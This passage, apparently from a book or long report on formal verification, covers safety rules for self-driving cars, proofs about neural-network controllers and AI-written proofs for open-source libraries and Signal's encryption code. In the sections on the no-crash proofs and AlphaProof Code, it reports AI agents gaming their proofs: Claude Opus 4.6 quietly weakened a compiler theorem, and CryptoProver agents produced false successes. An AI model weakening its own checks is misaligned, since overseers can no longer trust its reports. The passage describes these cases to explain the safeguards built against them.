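Choosing $b_{\text{front}}$ means deciding how much to trust other drivers. A higher value accounts for more drivers' braking but makes the car keep a longer distance, and with an infinite value the car would treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that regulators should set these limits, because they define what each driver may reasonably expect of the others. If everybody respected the limits and responded as RSS requires, there would be no accidents, which they call "utopia". The single-lane theorem also assumes that cars never roll backwards, as a simple version of the Métro's safety rule would. The full version of RSS has separate rules for vehicles moving towards each other.

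Perception is a bigger problem because the safe-distance formula uses the true speeds and gap, but a car has only estimates from its cameras, radar and other sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent systems for detecting each object. They calculate that developers could then validate perception with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion.

The saving comes from multiplying small probabilities. If each of two systems fails about once in 30,000 hours of driving, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But independence is a strong assumption. Heavy rain can impair several kinds of sensor at once, and two systems that learned from similar data may both misjudge an object new to both. If 1% of failures affected both systems, they would fail together about once in three million hours,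 about 300 times as often as the target allows.

Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a more formal approach called a perception contract, which bounds the perception system's error. Engineers can then prove that the controller is safe for every error within the bound. With the numbers above, if the estimated gap may be wrong by up to 5 metres, the car should add 5 metres to its safe distance. If the car may overestimate the front car's speed by 1 m/s, it should add almost 4 metres more.

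This works for measurement errors, but not if the car fails to detect a vehicle at all, because no extra margin compensates for an obstacle missing from the calculation. Somebody also has to show that the contract holds on real roads, and for a learned perception system that evidence is again statistical.

### The debate over provably safe self-driving

In 2024 the AI policy researcher David Manheim defended provable safety against its critics, using self-driving cars as his example. He argued that developers could prove a car safe relative to an explicit list of assumptions, then use ordinary safety engineering to make those assumptions more reliable. The proposal is modest by the standards of guaranteed safe AI, since it doesn't require a complete model of the world. After an accident, engineers would also know to check the assumptions, because if the proof is valid, at least one of them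 must have been false.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, replied that this approach handles known hazards well but can't guarantee safety in an open world. To be cautious at the right moments, a car must recognise when it doesn't understand what it sees, and existing methods do this well only in situations similar to their training data. Dietterich pointed out that the car must also predict the movements of toddlers, kangaroos and new kinds of personal transport, as well as other cars. In slides for a talk on safety engineering, Dietterich (2025) acknowledges that large vision models have brought major improvements but maintains that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new.

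Manheim and Dietterich disagree less than this suggests, since both accept that any proof will be conditional. Dietterich suggested judging progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The main question is whether they can shrink the assumption about perception enough for the proof to matter. Manheim's method works best for the assumptions that were already the easiest to check, such as a limit on braking, which is a number that engineers can compare with tests of real cars and raise if necessary. It works less well for the assumption that the car recognises everything that could be dangerous, because nobody can list the cases that a test would have to include.

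Dietterich added that to keep a car safe, developers must continue looking for anomalies and near misses after it goes into service, and correct the design when they find them. Budget cuts and staff turnover in the organisation responsible, which no theorem about the car covers, are in his view often the biggest threat to this work.

### Standards and robotaxis

Intel, then Mobileye's owner, offered RSS to the industry as an open framework, and it helped shape IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard that sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model for automated driving must consider, including how hard they may brake. The standard does not require developers to use RSS and leaves the numerical values open, so two cars could comply with it and still keep very different distances.

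Mobileye presents RSS as a "safety envelope" that rejects dangerous proposals from the separate software that plans the car's route and manoeuvres. As in ModelPlex, this separation allows the planner to be as complicated as its developers like. But a proof about the envelope doesn't extend to the perception system that supplies its data. Nobody has published a proof that an entire robotaxi, including its perception, will never cause a collision.

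The public case for robotaxis still rests mainly on crash statistics. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) disputes that these statistics show the cars are safer and concludes that we don't know. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues predicted this difficulty, although comparing minor crashes requires far fewer miles of driving than comparing deaths.

Another dispute is whether to count crashes in which the robotaxi was not to blame. Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* sets out the arguments for counting only crashes in which the robotaxi was at fault. One is that there might be far fewer crashes if all cars were robotaxis and none ever caused a crash, which closely resembles the "utopia" of RSS. In today's mixed traffic, however, a car could brake sharply whenever its sensors were unsure and be hit from behind repeatedly without ever violating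 the following-distance rule, so a guarantee about blame does not limit how often such crashes happen.

In one of the most serious robotaxi accidents, in October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Bloomberg, the robotaxi then drove another 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned beneath it. Cruise paid the victim a settlement of roughly $10 million, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. A proof that the robotaxi would never cause a collision would not have prevented the dragging, which followed a collision caused by somebody else. Preventing it would have required a separate rule against moving with a person underneath, and sensors to detect one.

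## Neural networks as controllers

A runtime monitor can keep a neural network's decisions within safe limits even if nobody understands the network. Researchers can also prove properties of the network itself. The best-studied example is a version of ACAS X for drones, in which neural networks replace the lookup table. Researchers proved properties of these networks, but the proofs did not show that the drones would avoid collisions.

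### Turning a network into cases

A simple neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, then adds them up together with a constant. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

In a ReLU network, the only step that isn't linear is replacing each unit's negative total with zero. Once we assume which units have negative totals, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and standard software can quickly check whether any input breaks a given limit on the output. But $n$ units give up to $2^n$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

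Take a network with two units, whose input $x$ lies between −1 and 3:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Suppose the specification is that $y$ never exceeds 1.25. There are four cases:

- If both totals are negative, $y = 0$.
- If only the second is negative, $x$ is between 0 and 1 and $y = x$.
- If neither is negative, $x$ is at least 1 and $y = x - 2(x-1) = 2 - x$.
- The first can't be negative alone, because $x$ would have to be below 0 and at least 1.

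The output never exceeds 1, so the property holds.

### Bounds instead of cases

Current tools examine far fewer cases because they calculate bounds that cover many cases at once. The leading tool is α,β-CROWN, whose methods Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

1. **Intervals.** As in Astrée, the tool calculates a range for each unit. The first unit lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so $y$ is at most 3. This is too high because the first unit reaches 3 only when $x = 3$, while the second is 0 only when $x \le 1$.
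2. **Linear bounds.** CROWN keeps track of how each unit depends on $x$ by enclosing it between straight lines. The first unit is at most $\tfrac{3}{4}(x+1)$, and the second is at least $\lambda(x-1)$ for any slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Therefore
$$y \le \tfrac{3}{4}(x+1) - 2\lambda(x-1)$$
With $\lambda = 0$, the bound is still 3.
3. **Better slopes.** α-CROWN searches for the best slope. At $\lambda = \tfrac{3}{8}$ the terms in $x$ cancel, leaving $y \le 1.5$. This is still above 1.25, so the tool can't yet decide.
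4. **Splitting.** The tool now treats negative and non-negative $x$ separately. If $x$ is negative, $y = 0$. Otherwise the first unit equals $x$, and $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives $y \le x - (x-1) = 1$, which proves the property.

The β in the name refers to a way of including the conditions of each split when calculating the bounds. Graphics processors can then handle tens of thousands of splits in parallel, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). If the bounds are still too loose when time runs out, the tool returns "unknown".

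### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

The drone version, ACAS Xu, tells an aircraft to turn left or right instead of climbing or descending. Its table took up more than 2 GB, which worried developers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks, which together take up less than 3 MB, to imitate the table. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, which are doing nothing, turning weakly left or right, and turning strongly left or right.

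To check an early prototype, Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. Their program, Reluplex, lets units temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits into cases only when repeated repairs fail. It often needed to split on only about 10% of the units before the rest were settled. The team checked ten properties, including these:

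| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "do nothing" scores well enough | proved for 41 networks, timed out for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "do nothing" | proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | proved for the one network checked | 5 hours |
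| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | timed out | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "do nothing" | false for the one network checked | 11 hours |

For the last property, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already suggested a discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "do nothing" is never the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 networks. The team decided that this failure was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the specification had in effect been too strong.

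These checks are now easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of about two minutes per combination. α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

### Collisions despite the proofs

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the aircraft avoid each other when the networks give new advice every second. They generously assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

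Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so they could run the networks on every possible rounded input. They then started from states in which the aircraft were already within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, and worked backwards second by second. If a path led back to a state outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

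This usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision. The intruder's direction had just passed from −180° to 180°, which are the same direction but far apart as inputs to the network.

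These results don't contradict the proofs by Katz and colleagues, because networks that always advise a turn when an intruder is directly ahead may still advise it too late or in the wrong direction, or reverse it a second later.

Bak and Tran proved that drones flying at 1,000 feet per second or more avoid collisions. The proof, which covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, applies only to the version with rounded inputs. At 964 feet per second, they found a case in which the original networks failed to prevent a collision.

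Random simulation would probably have missed that case. When the aircraft were at different altitudes and converging, simulations averaged 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. In 150 million such encounters, no collision involved a drone flying faster than 343 feet per second.

The prototype's failures don't show that ACAS Xu as a whole is unsafe. Bak and Tran also didn't separate the networks' own errors from any already in the table the networks imitated.

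### Learned safety certificates

Working backwards from every collision is feasible only when a few numbers describe the system. An alternative is to find a certificate, a function of the system's state that reduces safety over unlimited time to a condition on a single step. Let $g(x)$ be the state one step after $x$, with the controller and the physics combined. A barrier function $B$ must meet three conditions:

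- $B(x) \le 0$ for every starting state.
- $B(x) > 0$ for every unsafe state.
- If $B(x) \le 0$, then $B(g(x)) \le 0$.

By induction, the system never reaches an unsafe state. This is the same argument as for the car braking before a wall, except that a neural network can learn the invariant. A Lyapunov function $V$ proves stability instead, for example that a drone returns to a steady hover. It is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step:

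$$V(g(x)) < V(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ other than the target}$$

Training gives only a candidate for $B$ or $V$, which may be wrong. Li and colleagues show how to combine the controller, the physics and the certificate into one large function, so that α,β-CROWN can check the conditions over a whole region of states. Researchers can add any counterexample to the training data and try again.

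In the 2026 competition, one set of 12 problems concerned certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all of them, and half of the certificates were wrong. Another set concerned the stability of a simulated drone with six state variables. Two tools settled all 80 cases and proved 68. The benchmark's designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, to make verification easier. The proofs therefore cover a drone that moves as this network predicts, and any difference from a real drone is an error in the environment model.

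Cameras add another difficulty, since no simple formula connects an aircraft's position to the pixels its camera records. For a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, researchers used a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and most of the tools that attempted this benchmark settled every case. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so a real image with an unexpected object on the taxiway may fall outside them.

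### Larger networks and weaker properties

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, or learned numbers. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 each. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties that the organisers set for VGGNet16, but these were much narrower than collision avoidance. They were examples of local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular image don't change the network's answer:

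$$\forall x': \quad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x)$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ and $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted change. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover another taken from a different angle.

Even this property is often false or hard to prove. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier trained to be easy to verify. It labelled 84% of a standard set of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 66% when each colour value was allowed to change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

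Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The competition's two vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers had simplified them. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 robustness properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but this result is hard to assess because the designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" would rarely be caught. The organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

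### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verification methods treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round their results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$. The exact answer is 1, but a computer using standard double precision returns 0 if it does the addition first, because $2^{53} + 1$ is rounded to $2^{53}$. It returns 1 if it does the subtraction first. The same network can therefore give different outputs on two processors that add numbers in different orders.

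*TAO* (2025) points out that a network proved correct in exact arithmetic can still fail when it runs, because of rounding error. The risk is greatest when the network comes very close to violating the property. A safety margin larger than any possible rounding error would solve this, but someone has to calculate its size. Bak and Tran avoided the problem by running the actual networks.

Rounding also affects the verifiers. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex could not guarantee its results because it used ordinary computer arithmetic. The competition's old rules allowed small numerical errors in the inputs, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another found an accepted "counterexample" to it. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026.

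Most of these tools don't produce a proof that a small, independent checker can inspect, so the verifier is a large part of the trusted base. The organisers rejected 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN, which came first. They rejected none from Vibecheck, which came second, although its developers, including Bak, had used Claude to write it in two months. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof for every claim that a property holds.

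### The distance to frontier language models

Developers of frontier language models rarely publish the models' sizes, but OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. That is more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16 and about two million times as many as the competition's vision transformers.

Some of this gap is an engineering problem. The verifier must store the network's weights and a large amount of information about its bounds, which quickly fills GPU memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two GPUs, which reduced peak memory use by more than a third on some networks without changing the bounds.

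Loose bounds are harder to fix, because errors in them grow from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the work differently, replacing some linear bounds with intervals, the final bounds moved by up to about 6 on a four-layer network and about 800 on a six-layer one.

Researchers have started to apply similar methods to older language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports tests on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. For 20 of 50 samples, the method certified that tiny changes to the numbers representing the input would not change the predicted next token (a word or part of a word). This is weaker than a proof because the method depends on a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment.

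A much faster verifier would still need a specification. An engineer can describe a dangerous encounter for ACAS Xu with a few inequalities, since each input is a physical quantity and there are only five possible outputs. GPT-2, by contrast, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are around $10^{47}$ possible inputs of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a proof about all inputs is feasible only if a compact rule describes them, as a range of speeds does for an aircraft. Nobody has such a rule for "requests that might lead to harm".

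A small change also doesn't mean the same thing in text as in an image, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. One benchmark in the competition is meant to address this for two tiny classifiers, one of which detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. Researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, converted the versions into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. The classifier had to give the right answer everywhere in the box, and it failed for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of these failures may not matter, because a box can contain points that correspond to no sentence. A proof would also not cover rewordings outside the box or errors in the language model that converts sentences into numbers.

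The outputs are just as hard to specify. A rule banning a certain word is easy to write, but the model can express the same idea in other words. Specifying an AI agent's actions would also require a detailed model of the world, as with the chatbot that must never give harmful advice. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a weaker guarantee, a limit on the probability of unsafe output, but it still requires a definition of "unsafe".

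## AI-written proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, released results about ordinary libraries, most of whose developers, unlike those of seL4, CompCert and the Métro software, had not set out to verify their code. Claude wrote proofs that test programs built from 123 of these libraries cannot crash on any input below a certain size. Anthropic gives security as its motive, arguing that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer sufficient. Both companies stand to gain if customers believe that AI can do this work, but other people can check the proofs they publish.

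### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and checks whether any of them crash it. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously for open-source projects. To use it, a programmer writes an entry point, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The existing entry point for cJSON, a small library for the JSON data format, reads the first few bytes as settings. It then has the library parse the rest as JSON, convert the result back to text and free the memory.

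The programmer doesn't have to describe the correct output, because a crash is wrong whatever the input was. An entry point is therefore most of a specification already. Where the fuzz test checks that the program survives the inputs somebody tried, the theorem covers all of them:

$$\forall x:\quad |x| < 64\ \text{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; P(x)\ \text{exits normally}$$

Here $P$ is the compiled test program and $|x|$ is the length of its input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit excludes crashes, memory-safety errors and failures of assertions, the checks that programmers write into their code. Memory-safety errors need separate mention because they often don't cause a crash. A program that writes one byte past the end of an array may corrupt other data and keep running, and an attacker may be able to exploit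 the corruption.

The size limit still leaves a number of possible inputs with more than 150 million digits.

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications, building models and choosing the right assumptions. This project did not need new specifications because it used fuzz tests, whose entry points programmers had already written for another purpose.

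Astrée, the analyser that Airbus uses, also needs no specification for most of the errors it looks for. But it benefited from the simple structure of flight-control software, whereas libraries that read file formats often allocate memory while running and use functions that call themselves.

### Proving, getting stuck and patching

Proving such a theorem is also a way of looking for bugs. As a simplified example, suppose a program reads two lengths, $a$ and $b$, from its input as 32-bit numbers. It then copies two strings of those lengths into a buffer with room for 100 bytes. Before copying, it checks that $a + b$ is at most 100. The processor keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the sum, so the proof that both strings fit requires this statement:

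$$\forall a, b < 2^{32}:\quad (a + b) \bmod 2^{32} \le 100 \;\Rightarrow\; a + b \le 100$$

The statement is false. If $a$ is 4,294,967,295 and $b$ is 2, the processor calculates a sum of 1, the check passes, and the program tries to copy about four billion bytes into the buffer. Whoever is writing the proof gets stuck here and can work out the input that causes the overflow.

Only about one random pair of lengths in 43 million passes the check, but nearly all of those would cause an overflow. A fuzzer running a thousand inputs a second could find such a pair within a day. If the input must also contain a correct 32-bit checksum before the program reaches this code, the odds fall to about one in $10^{17}$. Real fuzzers do better than chance because they keep inputs that reach new parts of the program and vary them, but checksums are a well-known obstacle.

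The repaired code first checks that $a$ is at most 100, then that $b$ is at most $100 - a$. Neither check can wrap around, so the copying is safe and the proof can continue with the recompiled program.

A proof can get stuck even when the program has no bug. To prove that a loop is safe, Claude has to find an invariant that is both true and strong enough. For example, knowing that a loop's counter is never negative doesn't establish that the loop stays inside the buffer. Claude then needs a stronger invariant, such as an upper limit on the counter, and the program can stay as it is. An actual input that makes the program fail shows that the program needs fixing.

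OpenNET, a Russian technology news site, reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed. They included some logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

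A bad patch could make the proof easy by causing the library to reject valid files, since even a program that ignores its input and exits immediately satisfies the no-crash theorem. This is a reasonable worry because Claude Opus 4.6 weakened the theorem about the CertiCoq compiler without reporting it. Somebody therefore has to review each patch or run the library's other tests on the patched version. Even a good patch protects users only once they install a version that includes it.

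The proofs Anthropic is publishing are for programs that needed no changes, so this problem doesn't arise for them. Anthropic is also publishing specifications of programs that Claude could not prove safe. The 123 libraries are therefore the cases where the method worked, and its success rate on open-source software in general may be lower.

### Why the proofs are about machine code

Claude's theorems concern the compiled instructions rather than the C source code. The programs were compiled for RISC-V, the processor family that also appears in the seL4 and Ethereum projects. In a model of such a processor, each instruction is a precise rule for changing the machine's state. For example, an instruction that adds registers $i$ and $j$ and puts the result in register $k$ has this effect:

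$$R'(k) = (R(i) + R(j)) \bmod 2^{64}, \qquad pc' = pc + 4$$

$R$ is the contents of the registers before the instruction, and $R'$ is their contents afterwards. The program counter, $pc$, is the address of the current instruction, and it moves forward by the instruction's length of four bytes. Running the program means applying such rules repeatedly. The proof attaches facts to particular addresses, such as the start of a loop, and shows that they are true whenever the program reaches those addresses.

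Proving properties of the machine code removes the compiler from the trusted base. Suppose a programmer tries to detect overflow by adding two positive signed integers and testing whether the sum is negative. The C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume it never happens and delete the test. The source would still contain a safety check that the processor never performs. A proof about the machine code has to account for the instructions the compiler actually produced, and it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the C standard.

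Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives two more reasons to work with compiled programs. The formal model can be smaller than a complete model of a programming language, and the same method works for many languages and compilers. Leip's employer, the security company Zellic, used frontier AI models with expert guidance to verify a complete Linux program for 64-bit x86 processors. Leip believes this is the first published proof of its kind.

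x86 matters because far more computers use it, but Leip notes that it is notably harder to model than RISC-V. RISC-V has a few dozen basic instructions, mostly of the same length. x86 instructions vary from 1 to 15 bytes, and many of them also change a set of status flags that later instructions may read.

In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove that parts of the source code of a widely used decompression library are memory-safe. The proofs are about the code in Clight, a simplified form of C that CompCert uses as an intermediate language. They also proved a limited kind of correctness, that if the code finishes, its result agrees with a mathematical model. Both results assume that the calling program meets certain conditions and that some functions outside the proof behave as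 described.

A proof about source code does not cover code added during the build process, which turns the source into the finished file. In 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund discovered that somebody had inserted a backdoor into the same library, liblzma, during this process. A proof about the finished file would have had to include the backdoor, but a theorem that the library never crashes could still have been true, because a backdoor can work without crashing anything.

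Another practical disadvantage of a machine-code proof is that it covers only one sequence of bytes. Compiling the same library for an x86 laptop or an Arm phone produces a different program, to which the theorem doesn't apply. The bugs that Claude fixed in the source are gone on every processor, but the guarantee covers only the RISC-V version, which most people don't run.

### Checking the models

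The processor model is part of the trusted base, and a mistake in it could undermine the proofs for all 239 entry points. CompCert's developers made such a mistake when their PowerPC model left out the limit on memory offsets. Engineers usually look for these mistakes by running the same instructions on the model and on real hardware and comparing the results. Like any testing, this can miss mistakes, but because many proofs can share one model, engineers can put much more effort into testing it than they could into testing each library.

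OpenNET describes a large comparison of this kind in another part of the project, where Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python. The project used Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. Nobody can prove that the description is accurate, because CPython is a large C program without a complete mathematical definition. The researchers therefore ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both interpreters.

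The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements turned out to be known edge cases. Since the new interpreter provably follows the description, a disagreement usually means that the description differs from CPython, so the test checks the description as well as the code. But if only one program in ten million exposed some further mismatch, a test of this size would miss it about 84% of the time.

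Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the format's public standard. This goes beyond showing that the code doesn't crash, because the standard defines which data is valid. For example, the first two bytes, read as a single number, must be a multiple of 31. Many zlib files begin with the bytes 120 and 156, which make 30,876, or 31 × 996. The standard is written in English, so somebody had to translate rules like this into mathematics. If the translation contained a mistake, the proof would show that the code conforms to a different format.

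### What the guarantee leaves out

The no-crash theorems cover only single-threaded programs, so they don't rule out errors that occur when two parts of a program change the same data at the same time. The programs are also static binaries, single files that contain all the code they need. Most installed software instead loads shared libraries from separate files when it starts, and a different version of one of those files could behave differently. The proofs also depend on accurate models of Linux and RISC-V, and OpenNET notes that the proofs don't cover abnormal hardware behaviour.

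The model also assumes a fixed amount of available memory. This improves on CompCert's model, in which memory requests always succeed, but the theorem does not cover computers with less memory available than this amount.

A more important restriction is that the theorems cover only entry points, not whole libraries. In a blog post, Joshua Rogers describes memory-safety flaws that affect every version of cJSON up to 1.7.19. Other people had already reported several of them, in some cases years ago, and all of them are still in the code. Such flaws can coexist with a valid proof about cJSON's entry point, a test that parses text and prints it again. An application can also call functions that edit the data, or call functions in an order the test never uses, and the theorem doesn't rule out flaws there, however many inputs it covers.

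For the same reason, "123 verified libraries" would be a misleading summary. Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use the label "formally verified" for many different things.

Finally, a library can run without crashing and give wrong answers. If cJSON read the number 10 as 100, the theorem would still be true. The no-crash property is still valuable because attackers often use memory errors to take control of a computer.

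### What the proofs cost

The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, but the seL4 group proved a much stronger property. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports a total of 180 million lines for the new project, which works out at about 750,000 per entry point. For one program of 18,000 instructions, OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq, or about 33 lines per instruction.

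The seL4 group wrote its 165,000 lines of kernel-specific proof in 11 person-years, or 15,000 lines per person-year. At that rate, 180 million lines would take 12,000 person-years. No human team would write such long proofs, so this figure exaggerates the labour saved. But the comparison does show that a proof's length is no longer a good guide to the effort of writing it. Keles puts Claude's total Rocq output for the project at a billion lines, which may include attempts left out of the finished proofs.

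The price of AI-written proofs also depends on the software around the model. *RAIN* (2026) presents an agent built to write Rocq proofs and compares it with general-purpose coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agent proved over 90% of the theorems in a collection whose proofs were published after the underlying language model was released, so the model could not have memorised them. It also cost significantly less than the general-purpose agents. Proofs may therefore get cheaper even if the models and their prices stay the same.

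AI-written proofs still require human work. Shlyakhtun and colleagues count 1,595 agent sessions for a single decoding function. The agents wrote the proofs, while people controlled the models and specifications and approved every revision to them. The no-crash project needed less human work per library because so many of its theorems shared the same form and the same machine model.

Maintenance may be the largest cost. Popular libraries change often, and even a small edit to the source can cause the compiler to rearrange instructions throughout the program, so the old theorem no longer applies to the new file. No person could update a 600,000-line proof by hand for every release. The guarantee will last only if AI can repair or regenerate the proof each time and someone is willing to pay for that work on free software.

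## AI-written proofs for Signal's encryption code

Anthropic's no-crash theorems needed almost no new specifications. But a messaging app can run without crashing and still send messages that outsiders can read, so a useful theorem about it needs a definition of secrecy. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs of this kind for libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol. Variants of the protocol encrypt messages in Signal, WhatsApp, Google Messages and Messenger.

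*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI system that wrote the proofs. The theorems are about a compiled program that uses libsignal for one-to-one chats. They cover attackers who control the network and servers and may also steal one party's keys. Their most important assumption is that the underlying cryptographic functions are sound.

### What the Signal protocol promises

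A conversation starts with a handshake called PQXDH, in which two phones agree on a shared secret. The handshake combines a conventional method with one designed to resist future quantum computers. After that, a mechanism called the Triple Ratchet gives every message its own key. In simplified form, part of the ratchet works like this:

$$(c_{i+1},\, k_i) = F(c_i)$$

Here $k_i$ is the key for message $i$, $c_i$ is a secret that both phones store, and $F$ is a function that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Each phone deletes $c_i$ and $k_i$ after using them. A thief who copies $c_5$ can calculate $k_5$, $k_6$ and all the later keys, but not $k_4$. Earlier messages therefore stay secret after a theft, a property cryptographers call forward secrecy.

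To protect later messages too, the phones regularly add a new secret that the thief has never seen. They can agree on one in public using Diffie–Hellman. In a toy version, Alice picks the secret number 6 and sends the remainder of $5^6$ divided by 23, which is 8. Bob picks 15 and sends the remainder of $5^{15}$, which is 19. Alice then calculates $19^6$ and Bob calculates $8^{15}$, and both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 8 and 19, but with numbers of realistic size, no known method for ordinary computers can recover the shared secret from these in a reasonable time.

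The chat is then secure again, a property called post-compromise security. But an attacker who still has the stolen keys can intercept the exchange and substitute their own numbers, so the theorem guarantees recovery only if the attacker doesn't interfere with the next key update.

The third promise is authentication, meaning that a message that appears to come from Bob really does.

Researchers have checked designs like this for years. Symbolic Software (2026), which makes a tool for analysing protocols, mentions an analysis of a Signal model from 2016. But code based on a sound design can still be insecure if the programmer forgets one of its checks. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect such security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used protocol implementation.

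### The four parts of AlphaProof Code

1. **A specification agent** works with people to turn Signal's security goals into Lean. According to Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, the models that helped were Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Human experts reviewed every specification.
2. **A model of the processor** describes what each machine instruction does on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture. It plays the same part as the RISC-V model in Anthropic's project.
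3. **Prover agents** powered by Gemini search for the proofs without human help.
4. **A gatekeeper** accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms that it proves the approved specification.

The gatekeeper is there because AI agents sometimes make a proof easier by changing what it proves, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the CertiCoq compiler. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports similar "false successes" from CryptoProver, a system whose agents wrote proofs for two cryptographic libraries. Its developers added automatic gates to reject any change that weakens the claim, enlarges the trusted base or breaks another module. They warn that these gates block only the kinds of cheating someone anticipated.

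Fixing the statement in advance prevents the agents from weakening it. The result still depends on the people who approved the statement and on Lean's checker, which had a serious bug as recently as July.

### How much people had to read

Five people completed the proof work in four weeks and wrote none of the proofs by hand. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean for a program of about 140,000 instructions, or roughly 46 lines per instruction.

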